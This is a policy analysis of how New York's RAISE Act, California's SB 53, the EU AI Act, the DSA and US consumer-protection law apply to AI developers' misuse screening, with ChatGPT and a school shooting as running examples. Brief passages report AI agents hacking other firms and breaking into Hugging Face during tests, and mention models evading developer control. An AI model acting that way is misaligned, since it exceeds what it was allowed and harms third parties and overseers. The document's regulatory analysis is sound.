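The Act's final text divides enforcement between the attorney general, who handles the serious safety violations, and the DFS office, which handles registration and fees. Published summaries disagree about this. Davis Polk describes the same division, but Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* describes the attorney general's authority as exclusive, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes broad enforcement authority at DFS.

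| Failure | Who can act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer fails to publish or send a required document, such as its framework | Attorney general, by suing | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework | Attorney general, by suing | Same |
| It fails to report a critical safety incident | Attorney general, by suing | Same |
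| It fails to follow its own framework | Attorney general, by suing | Same |
| It operates without a current disclosure statement, or fails to correct false information in one | DFS office, after notice and a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| It fails to pay its fee | DFS office, after notice and a hearing | The amount owed |
| A smaller frontier developer breaks one of its duties | Nobody, under this Act | None |

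The two sets of penalties may overlap. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the company must "transmit", so the attorney general might seek up to $1 million from a company that never filed one. The strangest result is probably in the table's last row. A smaller developer must report a critical safety incident, but New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the codified penalty section, lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large developers.

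The caps on fines are low. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue, while Canada's Bill C-34 would allow a penalty of at least 3 percent. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by the state would be embarrassing, but the fines alone are unlikely to worry a company the size of OpenAI.

The Act doesn't let private individuals sue over violations, but it preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so victims of an attack could still bring negligence claims like those over Tumbler Ridge.

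### What DFS adds

Hochul's public case for the Act has mostly been about why a state should regulate AI at all. When she signed the original bill, she said the federal government was failing to protect the public, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. In the same announcement, the acting head of DFS, Kaitlin Asrow, pointed to the department's work on rules for financial companies that use AI. The governor wants the new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), to become a central authority for digital safety, with frontier developers as only its first subject, according to EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*.

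The department has experience with AI, but mostly as a risk to banks. In September 2026, for example, it told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new models might require them to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. That work gives its staff little practice in judging whether a chatbot company's reviewers dismissed the right flags.

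The New York Department of Financial Services' experience with writing rules is more useful. The department has told state legislators that it tailored its updated cybersecurity rules to the many types and sizes of business it regulates. Those rules require banks and insurers to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours and file an annual statement about their compliance. DIGIT could borrow from them, since the Act lets it adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the law and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency.

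DIGIT could probably require a large developer to report how many users its biological-weapons classifier flagged and what reviewers did about them. It probably could not require developers to tell the police about every user who threatens violence, because the Act is about catastrophic risk and its clause on further requirements concerns giving information to the office or the public. New York's courts enforce limits on agencies' authority. In 2014 the state's highest court struck down New York City's cap on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected lawmakers.

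DFS also has connections to other regulators. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. The Act lets DIGIT pass reports to other government bodies, so California could learn of an incident that a company had reported only to New York.

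DFS has less power over AI developers than over banks, however. When its examiners find a serious problem at a bank, DFS can act itself, but if DIGIT learns that a developer has abandoned its safeguards, it has to persuade the attorney general, a separately elected official, to sue.

### Continuous supervision

Bank regulators keep large banks under continuous supervision rather than relying on published plans and incident reports. A regulator follows each bank throughout the year, can demand almost any internal document, and assigns staff who come to know the bank well. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The teams read daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, met regularly with the bank's managers and specialists, and examined some subjects more closely. Some regulators station these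 staff at the bank, while others do nearly all of the work remotely.

A supervisor of this kind might notice that an AI developer's reviewers dismissed twice as many flags in March as in February. The classifier might have become worse and raised more false alarms, or a manager might have told reviewers to clear the backlog. The supervisor could ask the reviewers why, then read a sample of the dismissed flags to check their answer. Neither explanation would likely appear in a framework the company updates once a year.

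Frontier AI suits continuous supervision fairly well, because there are few companies to watch and their systems change quickly. But supervisors who spend years with one company may start to see things its way, or hope to work there. They also depend on the company to find and organize most of the information. At an AI developer, they might read private conversations, so the law would need to limit which ones they saw and what they could do with them.

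As Alston & Bird points out, the RAISE Act gives DFS authority over AI developers outside the financial industry, but not the powers DFS has over banks. The Act contains no right to enter a developer's offices, question its staff or inspect its logs. Each large developer must name people to receive the office's inquiries, but the Act doesn't specify what they have to answer.

DIGIT could write rules requiring more frequent and detailed reports, and a developer could volunteer for closer supervision. DFS might also argue that its general investigative powers extend to the Act, though nobody has yet tested that argument. Routine examinations like those at banks would probably need an amendment to the Act.

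They would also need more people. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 ratio, five developers would require 75 to 100 supervisors. If each cost $200,000 a year, the reported $10.4 million, which also has to cover computer systems, would pay for at most 52.

### Preparations by December 2026

DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026. Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became the deputy director responsible for the Act. DFS employees with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on it, and the state planned to hire more, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*.

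The office opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit had a designated leader but was still hiring. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* reports that James had also invited people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. Such a tip may be more useful than anything a company files for finding out that it broke a promise in its framework.

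DFS had issued guidance on registration and quarterly filings, but by early December there were no reports of draft rules. A state spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

A new state research center at Binghamton University may provide some technical help, as it will work with DIGIT to review the frameworks. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that 80 researchers there will test AI systems for safety and security. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the center can study only what companies disclose publicly. It could test whether a released chatbot will help with a dangerous request, but not how well the company's reviewers handled flagged activity.

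The White House objects to "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", as an official told Spangler, so the federal government may try to override the Act before DIGIT has much experience applying it.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. New York's RAISE Act will take effect about 18 months after the legislature passed the original bill. The two laws are very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls their required frameworks identical, though New York's wording is slightly more demanding. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one.

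New York and California differ mainly in which agency receives the reports and what it can do next. *Artificial intelligence models* (LegiScan, 2025) requires developers in California to report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster-response agency. They have 15 days after discovering an incident, compared with 72 hours in New York, but both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

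California has no equivalent of DIGIT. Its emergency office collects incident reports and internal-use summaries, but SB 53 doesn't give that office a general power to write new requirements. If California officials wanted developers to report blocked attempts to build biological weapons, they would probably have to ask the legislature, while DIGIT could at least try to require those reports by rule.

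California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York's final text has no such protection. But even SB 53 might not protect an employee who told state officials that company leaders had decided not to call the police about one possible shooter, because one shooter is unlikely to amount to a catastrophic risk.

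Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds independent audits, which are closer to a bank examination than anything in the New York or California law.

### The gap beneath catastrophic risk

New York and California define catastrophic risk in the same way, and the definition has two parts. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

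- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The Tumbler Ridge attack killed eight people and injured 27. Even if every injury was serious, the total of 35 is below the threshold. After January 1, OpenAI could make the same decision again, closing an account and telling nobody, without having to report anything to DIGIT.

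Lowering the casualty threshold wouldn't fix this. New York's earlier bill required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and the final text reduced that to more than 50. A threshold of ten would still exclude Tumbler Ridge, because the shooter used guns and carried out the attack herself. If a chatbot had helped plan the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, which killed 60 people, that attack would have met the casualty threshold but failed the second part of the definition.

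The table applies both parts to some possible screening failures and, for comparison, one success.

| What happens | Large enough? | Listed conduct by the model? | Incident report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer bans a future school shooter but doesn't refer her, and 35 people are killed or injured | No | No | No |
| Reviewers dismiss a flag on a user who later shoots 60 people dead | Yes | No | No |
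| Classifiers miss expert-level help with a pathogen that kills 100 people | Yes | Yes | Yes, after the harm |
| Classifiers catch the same user, and the developer bans him before he makes anything | No harm occurs | Possibly | No |
| A criminal directs a model step by step through a hack that causes $2 billion in damage | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A criminal gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to cause the same damage alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
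| A gang uses a chatbot to write messages that cheat thousands of people out of $200 million | No | Probably not | No |
| A reviewer wrongly reports the novelist to the police | No | No | No |

The two hacking cases show how poorly the definition fits misuse. The law is less likely to cover the harm the more closely a criminal supervises the model, even though the developer's screening failed in the same way and the victims lost the same amount. The legislature seems to have had runaway AI agents in mind rather than hackers who use AI as a tool.

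Small attacks with weapons of mass destruction are a harder case. Suppose a model gives expert help with a pathogen that could have killed thousands, but the attacker botches the release and only ten people fall ill. The state could argue that the catastrophic risk partly came true. The developer could reply that a risk of more than 50 casualties has not "materialized" with only ten. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information available elsewhere in a substantially similar form, so the developer might argue that textbooks already contained what the model provided.

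The threshold affects the frameworks as well as incident reports, because the frameworks only have to address catastrophic risk. A developer's framework can cover biological weapons thoroughly without mentioning how the developer decides whether to call the police about a violent user. The Act would not cover the developer's false statements about those referrals either, though other laws might.

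Another New York law fills a small part of the gap. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and the attorney general's new unit may enforce it alongside the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). This requirement addresses danger to the user rather than to other people.

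The legislature would have to change the Act's list of conduct, as well as its numerical thresholds, to cover ordinary violence, fraud and human-directed hacking. DIGIT can recommend amendments in its annual reports, and Hochul has said she is looking for ways to build on the Act. Lawmakers would also need to decide what developers should do about these cases. Requiring a report within 72 hours on every threatening user would recreate the banks' problem of too many reports. If DIGIT's staff instead examined a sample of flags and referrals, as bank examiners might, they could also find harmless people the company had banned or reported.

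## ChatGPT under two European laws

Two European Union laws apply to ChatGPT. The AI Act covers the models behind it, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's platform law, covers its web search. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, is the main enforcer of both. Each law requires OpenAI to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The AI Act uses the term for dangers that come from a model's advanced capabilities, and the DSA uses it for dangers from a service with a very large number of users. Both laws affect parts of misuse screening that New York's RAISE Act leaves out, though screening isn't the main subject of either.

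### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different products. Such a model has systemic risk if its capabilities are among the most advanced, so that it could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. OpenAI's leading models almost certainly exceed the Act's threshold.

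The model's provider has these duties whatever product uses the model. If the publisher builds the novelist's writing app on an OpenAI model, OpenAI must still manage that model's systemic risks. Canada's Bill C-34 would instead put the duties on whoever operates the chatbot.

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of these models four extra duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing"
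- to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level"
- to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure

Misuse screening falls under the second duty, which expressly includes risks from the model's use. A developer that knows people are seeking help with biological weapons must act, but Article 55 doesn't specify how. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse and that most of the detail is in a separate Code of Practice.

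### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed, X has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

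The safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but one person planning a shooting would probably not count as one, because the Act limits systemic risk to harm that can spread at scale.

Safeguards against the risks that do count must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The Code's examples include "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs", training the model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users. Developers already monitor and filter with classifiers, and vetting users is a form of know-your-customer check. But a developer can choose other safeguards if it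 can justify the risk that remains.

Signatories must also monitor their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as analyzing logs in ways that protect privacy, collecting information about breaches of the usage policy, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A company that runs its own product on its model must monitor the model there, so OpenAI must do this in ChatGPT.

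This monitoring is meant to reveal problems with the model rather than identify dangerous customers. Suppose 1,000 people try to get instructions for making a virus more contagious, and 40 of them succeed. Under the Code, OpenAI would have to recognize that its safeguard was weak and reconsider whether the risk was acceptable. The Code has no rule on whether OpenAI should ban the 40 people or report them to the police.

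The AI Office sees more of a developer's plans than New York's officials are guaranteed to see. Signatories must give it an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report explaining each model's risks and safeguards. The public may get only a summary.

The definition of a serious incident is also much broader than New York's and includes an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death. Under the Code, a signatory must send an initial report within ten days of learning that its model was involved in a death, or within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If a ChatGPT user carried out a shooting like the one at Tumbler Ridge in a French town, OpenAI might therefore have to tell the AI Office afterward. If the model had given the attacker no help, OpenAI could argue that no report was due because receiving the attacker's messages did not lead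 to the deaths. Either way, the Act would not have required OpenAI to call the French police beforehand.

### From an information request to a fine

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over these models since August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The European Commission calls its informal technical dialogues with developers about compliance "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers when those talks are not enough.

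The European Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, it can ask a provider for the documents the provider must keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. It could ask OpenAI how many conversations its biological-weapons classifier flagged last month and how many of those flags reviewers dismissed. OpenAI might object to providing such detailed figures, but if its safety framework relies on human review, they are relevant to whether the safeguard works.

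If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk directly, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under an implementing regulation that took effect on August 10, the text of which is in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), evaluators may get access to the source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access the company's own staff have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

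An evaluation of this kind could show whether a determined user can get dangerous help from a model. It would be a poor test of the rest of misuse screening, especially with logging off, because OpenAI's reviewers could not assess conversations that its systems had not recorded. The AI Office would learn more about how well the reviewers work by requesting a sample of their past decisions.

If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk, for example by adding a classifier or restricting a capability to vetted users. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn from the market. In an emergency, it can order interim measures on preliminary evidence of a violation, before it opens formal proceedings.

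The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so for intentional or negligent violations of the Act, and for failures to answer a request, give access to a model or carry out a corrective measure. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

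### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026, almost certainly on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq gives August 29, which was a Saturday. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, published that weekend and that Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

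The Commission sent requests about copyright to more than 30 companies and requests about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations. It also asked how they monitor the use of their models after public release.

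The answers to that last question could give a European regulator a detailed account of how developers screen for misuse. The requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), and are not accusations.

In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of Brussels' requests for information. That month, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies because their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents, which happened during the companies' own tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 also mentions risks from a model's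 development. Either way, the incidents involved AI agents misbehaving on their own, so an investigation could take up much of the office's time without examining how the companies screen their customers.

The AI Office has few people to spare. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even then, the office would have fewer people supervising general-purpose models than the minimum of 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

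Some critics doubt that the office will learn of problems in time. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one complaint is that Brussels found out from a company blog. Euractiv's coverage casts doubt on this because it links to a story saying that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, though the notice could have arrived after the blog post. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, objected instead to Europe's response to the break-in, which it described to Soares as "silence".

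The Commission also faces pressure not to use its powers. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a "very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants early enforcement, expects the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

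On August 31, a week after the AI Office sent its requests, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. The Commission can designate a search engine or platform once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function over the six months to March, according to Search Engine Journal. That was about a third more than the 120.4 million it had disclosed the previous October.

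The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT differs from a typical search engine because it writes an answer instead of returning a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for a definition based on what a service does, under which ChatGPT would qualify. The Commission reached a similar conclusion, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

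The alternative was to treat ChatGPT as an online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Under the DSA, a platform stores information that its users provide and spreads it to the public at their request. Most ChatGPT conversations are private, so ChatGPT would fit this definition poorly. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT were part of a social network, as Grok is. In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over sexualized images made with Grok.

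Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have helped OpenAI, because platform law protects companies from liability for what their users upload. This probably overstates the benefit, because the DSA's protection for hosting services covers information that a user provided, and ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model. A court could therefore call ChatGPT a platform and still hold OpenAI responsible for its answers.

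The designation requires OpenAI to assess the risk that its service spreads illegal content, and the risks it poses to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit every year. It has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, twice the AI Act's percentage for failures involving models.

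The DSA could also let outsiders study misuse screening. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that vetted researchers can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether OpenAI's measures against those risks are adequate. A research team might ask for a sample of dismissed flags, with the users' identities removed, and check them as a bank examiner would. OpenAI could object on security or trade-secret grounds, and the sample would need strong privacy protection.

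OpenAI must send its first risk assessment to the Commission as soon as the assessment is finished, but doesn't have to publish it until three months after receiving the auditor's report. The public may therefore not see it until 2028.

### Conversations without a web search

The designation does not cover most of ChatGPT's conversations, according to a Politico report that Stan cites. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

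Coverage might therefore depend on whether the chatbot searched the web for a particular answer, as under the UK's Online Safety Act. The same classifiers check every answer, and a reviewer who assessed only the answers that involved a web search would miss most of what made the novelist's conversation alarming.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see two ways to extend OpenAI's risk assessment beyond ChatGPT's search function. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and OpenAI must assess risks from the design or functioning of its service and its "related systems". They think there is a case for treating the chat function as one of those systems. Even if that argument fails, they say, the assessment can examine how the underlying model selects, ranks and presents information, because that affects what search users see.

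The Commission designated Snapchat for its social-networking features, not its private messaging, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. OpenAI could similarly argue that a chat without a web search is outside the designated service. But Snapchat users write their messages to each other, while ChatGPT writes its answers both with and without a web search, often in the same conversation. Separating the two kinds of answer seems artificial, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled the matter.

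Much misuse screening would come under the DSA if the broader reading prevailed. Article 34 requires companies to assess risks from "the use made of" a service, and to consider their content moderation systems and how they enforce their terms and conditions. OpenAI would have to examine whether its classifiers, account bans and human reviews reduced or increased risks to the public.

The risks would still need to be systemic. A reviewer's mistake in dismissing one threatening user would not show that OpenAI had broken the law. If reviewers regularly missed threats in Hungarian because few of them could read it, that would be much closer to what the DSA covers. An auditor could find such a pattern even if no attack had happened.

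### Threats to life under Article 18

Article 18 of the DSA comes closer to a duty to call the police. It applies when a hosting provider becomes aware of information that creates a suspicion of a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of a person, whether the crime has happened, is in progress or is "likely to take place". The provider must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the EU country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country that is, it must inform the authorities where it is established, the EU police agency Europol, or both.

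Article 18 sets a lower threshold than OpenAI's test for referrals because the danger need not be imminent. It could cover a murder that someone is likely to commit eight months from now. If Jesse Van Rootselaar had lived in the EU and Article 18 had applied to her chats, OpenAI would have struggled to defend banning her account without telling the police, because a reviewer who considers a user dangerous enough to ban for violence will often have at least the suspicion that Article 18 requires.

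Designation as a search engine doesn't trigger Article 18, because the article covers only hosting services. The DSA divides intermediaries into services that transmit information, store it temporarily to speed up transmission, or host it. It defines search engines separately and doesn't put them in any of those groups.

OpenAI may be a hosting provider for other reasons. Hosting means storing information that a user provided, at that user's request. ChatGPT keeps chat histories and uploaded files, and lets users build custom versions of the chatbot and share them with others. The custom versions are the clearest example of hosting. Chat histories are a harder case. OpenAI could argue that it stores a prompt mainly to generate the next answer, but users might reasonably disagree because they can return to saved conversations months later.

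If only some of ChatGPT's features count as hosting, the scope of the reporting duty is also open to dispute. Article 18 refers to "any information" that a hosting provider becomes aware of, so one could argue that OpenAI must report a threat it finds anywhere in ChatGPT. A narrower and perhaps more natural reading limits the duty to the features that host users' information. OpenAI would then have to report a murder plan that a user wrote into a shared custom chatbot, but might not have to report the same plan in an ordinary chat.

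Even on the broad reading, Article 18 would not require OpenAI to look for dangerous users. The DSA forbids governments to impose a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they store or to seek out illegal activity. According to its preamble, Article 18 also gives companies no legal basis for profiling users to find possible crimes. A company that screens carefully would therefore have more to report than one that doesn't, as is also true under the US duty to report child sexual abuse material.

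The classification also matters to people whom OpenAI wrongly bans. A hosting provider must give a user reasons when it suspends an account for breaking its terms. If the service is also an online platform, the user can complain through a free internal process and then go to an independent dispute body. Search engines don't have these duties. The hosting label would therefore help the novelist if OpenAI banned her, but it would also make OpenAI more likely to report her to the police.

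Intermediaries of every category must explain their moderation rules and enforce them with due regard for users' fundamental rights. These duties give the novelist some protection but do not guarantee a way to have a particular ban reconsidered.

### Where the two laws overlap

In July 2026, a month before the Commission designated ChatGPT, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which rewrote Article 75. That article determines who supervises AI systems, the finished products built on models. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over most systems whose developer also built the underlying model. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, so OpenAI deals with one AI Act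 authority for it instead of one in each of the EU's 27 countries. Certain sensitive uses, such as the administration of justice, are exceptions.

For these products, the amendment lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The office can impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a company resists. Inspectors could question reviewers about the flags they dismissed, which New York's office has no express right to do.

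However, these inspection powers are for enforcing the rules on AI systems, while the broad duty to reduce systemic risk is one of the rules on models. Most of the system rules that apply to a general chatbot have little to do with misuse. An important exception, in effect since December 2, 2026, bans AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must take account of foreseeable misuse and "correct observed or reported misuse". A company with an image generator therefore needs some way to learn what its users are doing with it, though this rule doesn't require it to report them to the police.

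The table compares the three sets of rules that now apply to ChatGPT.

| | AI Act rules for models | AI Act rules for systems | DSA rules for very large search engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they cover | OpenAI's most capable models, in any product | ChatGPT as a finished product | ChatGPT's search function, and perhaps its other conversations |
| Closest duty to misuse screening | Reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Safeguard against illegal sexual images | Reduce risks to users and the public, including through moderation |
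| Who enforces them | AI Office | AI Office | Commission, with Ireland's regulator |
| How the authority can check | Information requests and model evaluations | Information requests and inspections | Risk assessments, audits, data requests and inspections |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned systems; 3% or €15 million for most other violations | 6% of turnover |
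| When enforcement can start | August 2026 | August 2026 for most chatbot rules; December 2026 for the new ban | January 2027 for the additional duties |

Ireland is involved because OpenAI's European company is based there. The Commission alone enforces the DSA's additional duties for very large services, including risk assessments and audits. It shares enforcement of the general rules with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media and online-safety regulator, which can act on a violation as long as the Commission hasn't opened proceedings over the same violation. If Article 18 applied to ChatGPT, the Irish regulator could investigate why OpenAI had failed to report a French user.

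OpenAI may have to assess some of the same risks twice. Suppose ChatGPT becomes good at persuading lonely people to distrust their families. OpenAI might have to treat this as harmful manipulation by the model under the AI Act and as a risk to users' mental well-being under the DSA. To limit this duplication, the AI Act's preamble says that when a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, a company that manages the risks under the DSA should be presumed to meet the matching AI Act duties. The presumption doesn't apply to significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover.

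That will save OpenAI only part of the work. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create binding rules, and OpenAI also sells its models to businesses whose products the ChatGPT designation doesn't cover. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other. Some repetition may be useful, because a DSA auditor could notice a weakness in account bans that an evaluator testing the model would miss.

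The AI Office and the Commission's DSA staff work in the same department, but they can't pool everything they learn. Information that the AI Office collects with its new powers over AI systems can be used only to enforce the AI Act. If AI Office inspectors found that OpenAI's reviewers were ignoring threats against minors, the DSA staff might have to request the evidence again.

Apart from Article 18, neither law requires OpenAI to refer dangerous users to the police. Neither requires it to publish how many users it refers, or to verify users' identities as a bank would. Both laws also leave in place EU privacy rules that limit how much a company can collect and examine people's conversations.

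People who suspect that screening has gone wrong also have unequal access to the regulators. The novelist could complain under the DSA to her own country's regulator, which could pass the complaint to Ireland's. She couldn't use the AI Office's public complaint tool to argue that OpenAI had neglected its systemic-risk duties, because the tool doesn't cover the rules for models. The publisher of her writing app could complain that OpenAI had broken those rules, since the app builds on the model, but it would have to give its name, and OpenAI might later see the file. Only people with a professional connection to a developer, such as its employees, can report a suspected violation to the AI Office anonymously.

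## Consumer-protection law: California's OpenAI lawsuit and the FTC

New York's RAISE Act and the EU's laws require developers to describe their safeguards. A developer whose description is false can be punished under American consumer-protection law, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban that Congress passed in 1938, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. They can all sue AI developers without a new statute. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

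### False promises and silence

The FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company fooled any particular customer, according to Free Press (2026), an advocacy group.

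Suppose a developer advertises that trained staff review every conversation its classifiers flag for violence, but they review only one in ten. The claim is specific and false, so only its materiality is in doubt. Many customers may not care how the company screens everyone else, but a school choosing a chatbot for its students might, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. A developer that said only that it "takes safety seriously" would be much harder to sue, because courts assume that reasonable people don't rely on vague boasts.

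The FTC brought a similar case in 2024 against Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools. It alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Misuse screening similarly has to catch misuse without blocking harmless requests. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was then used in a school stabbing. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it didn't require the company to improve its scanners.

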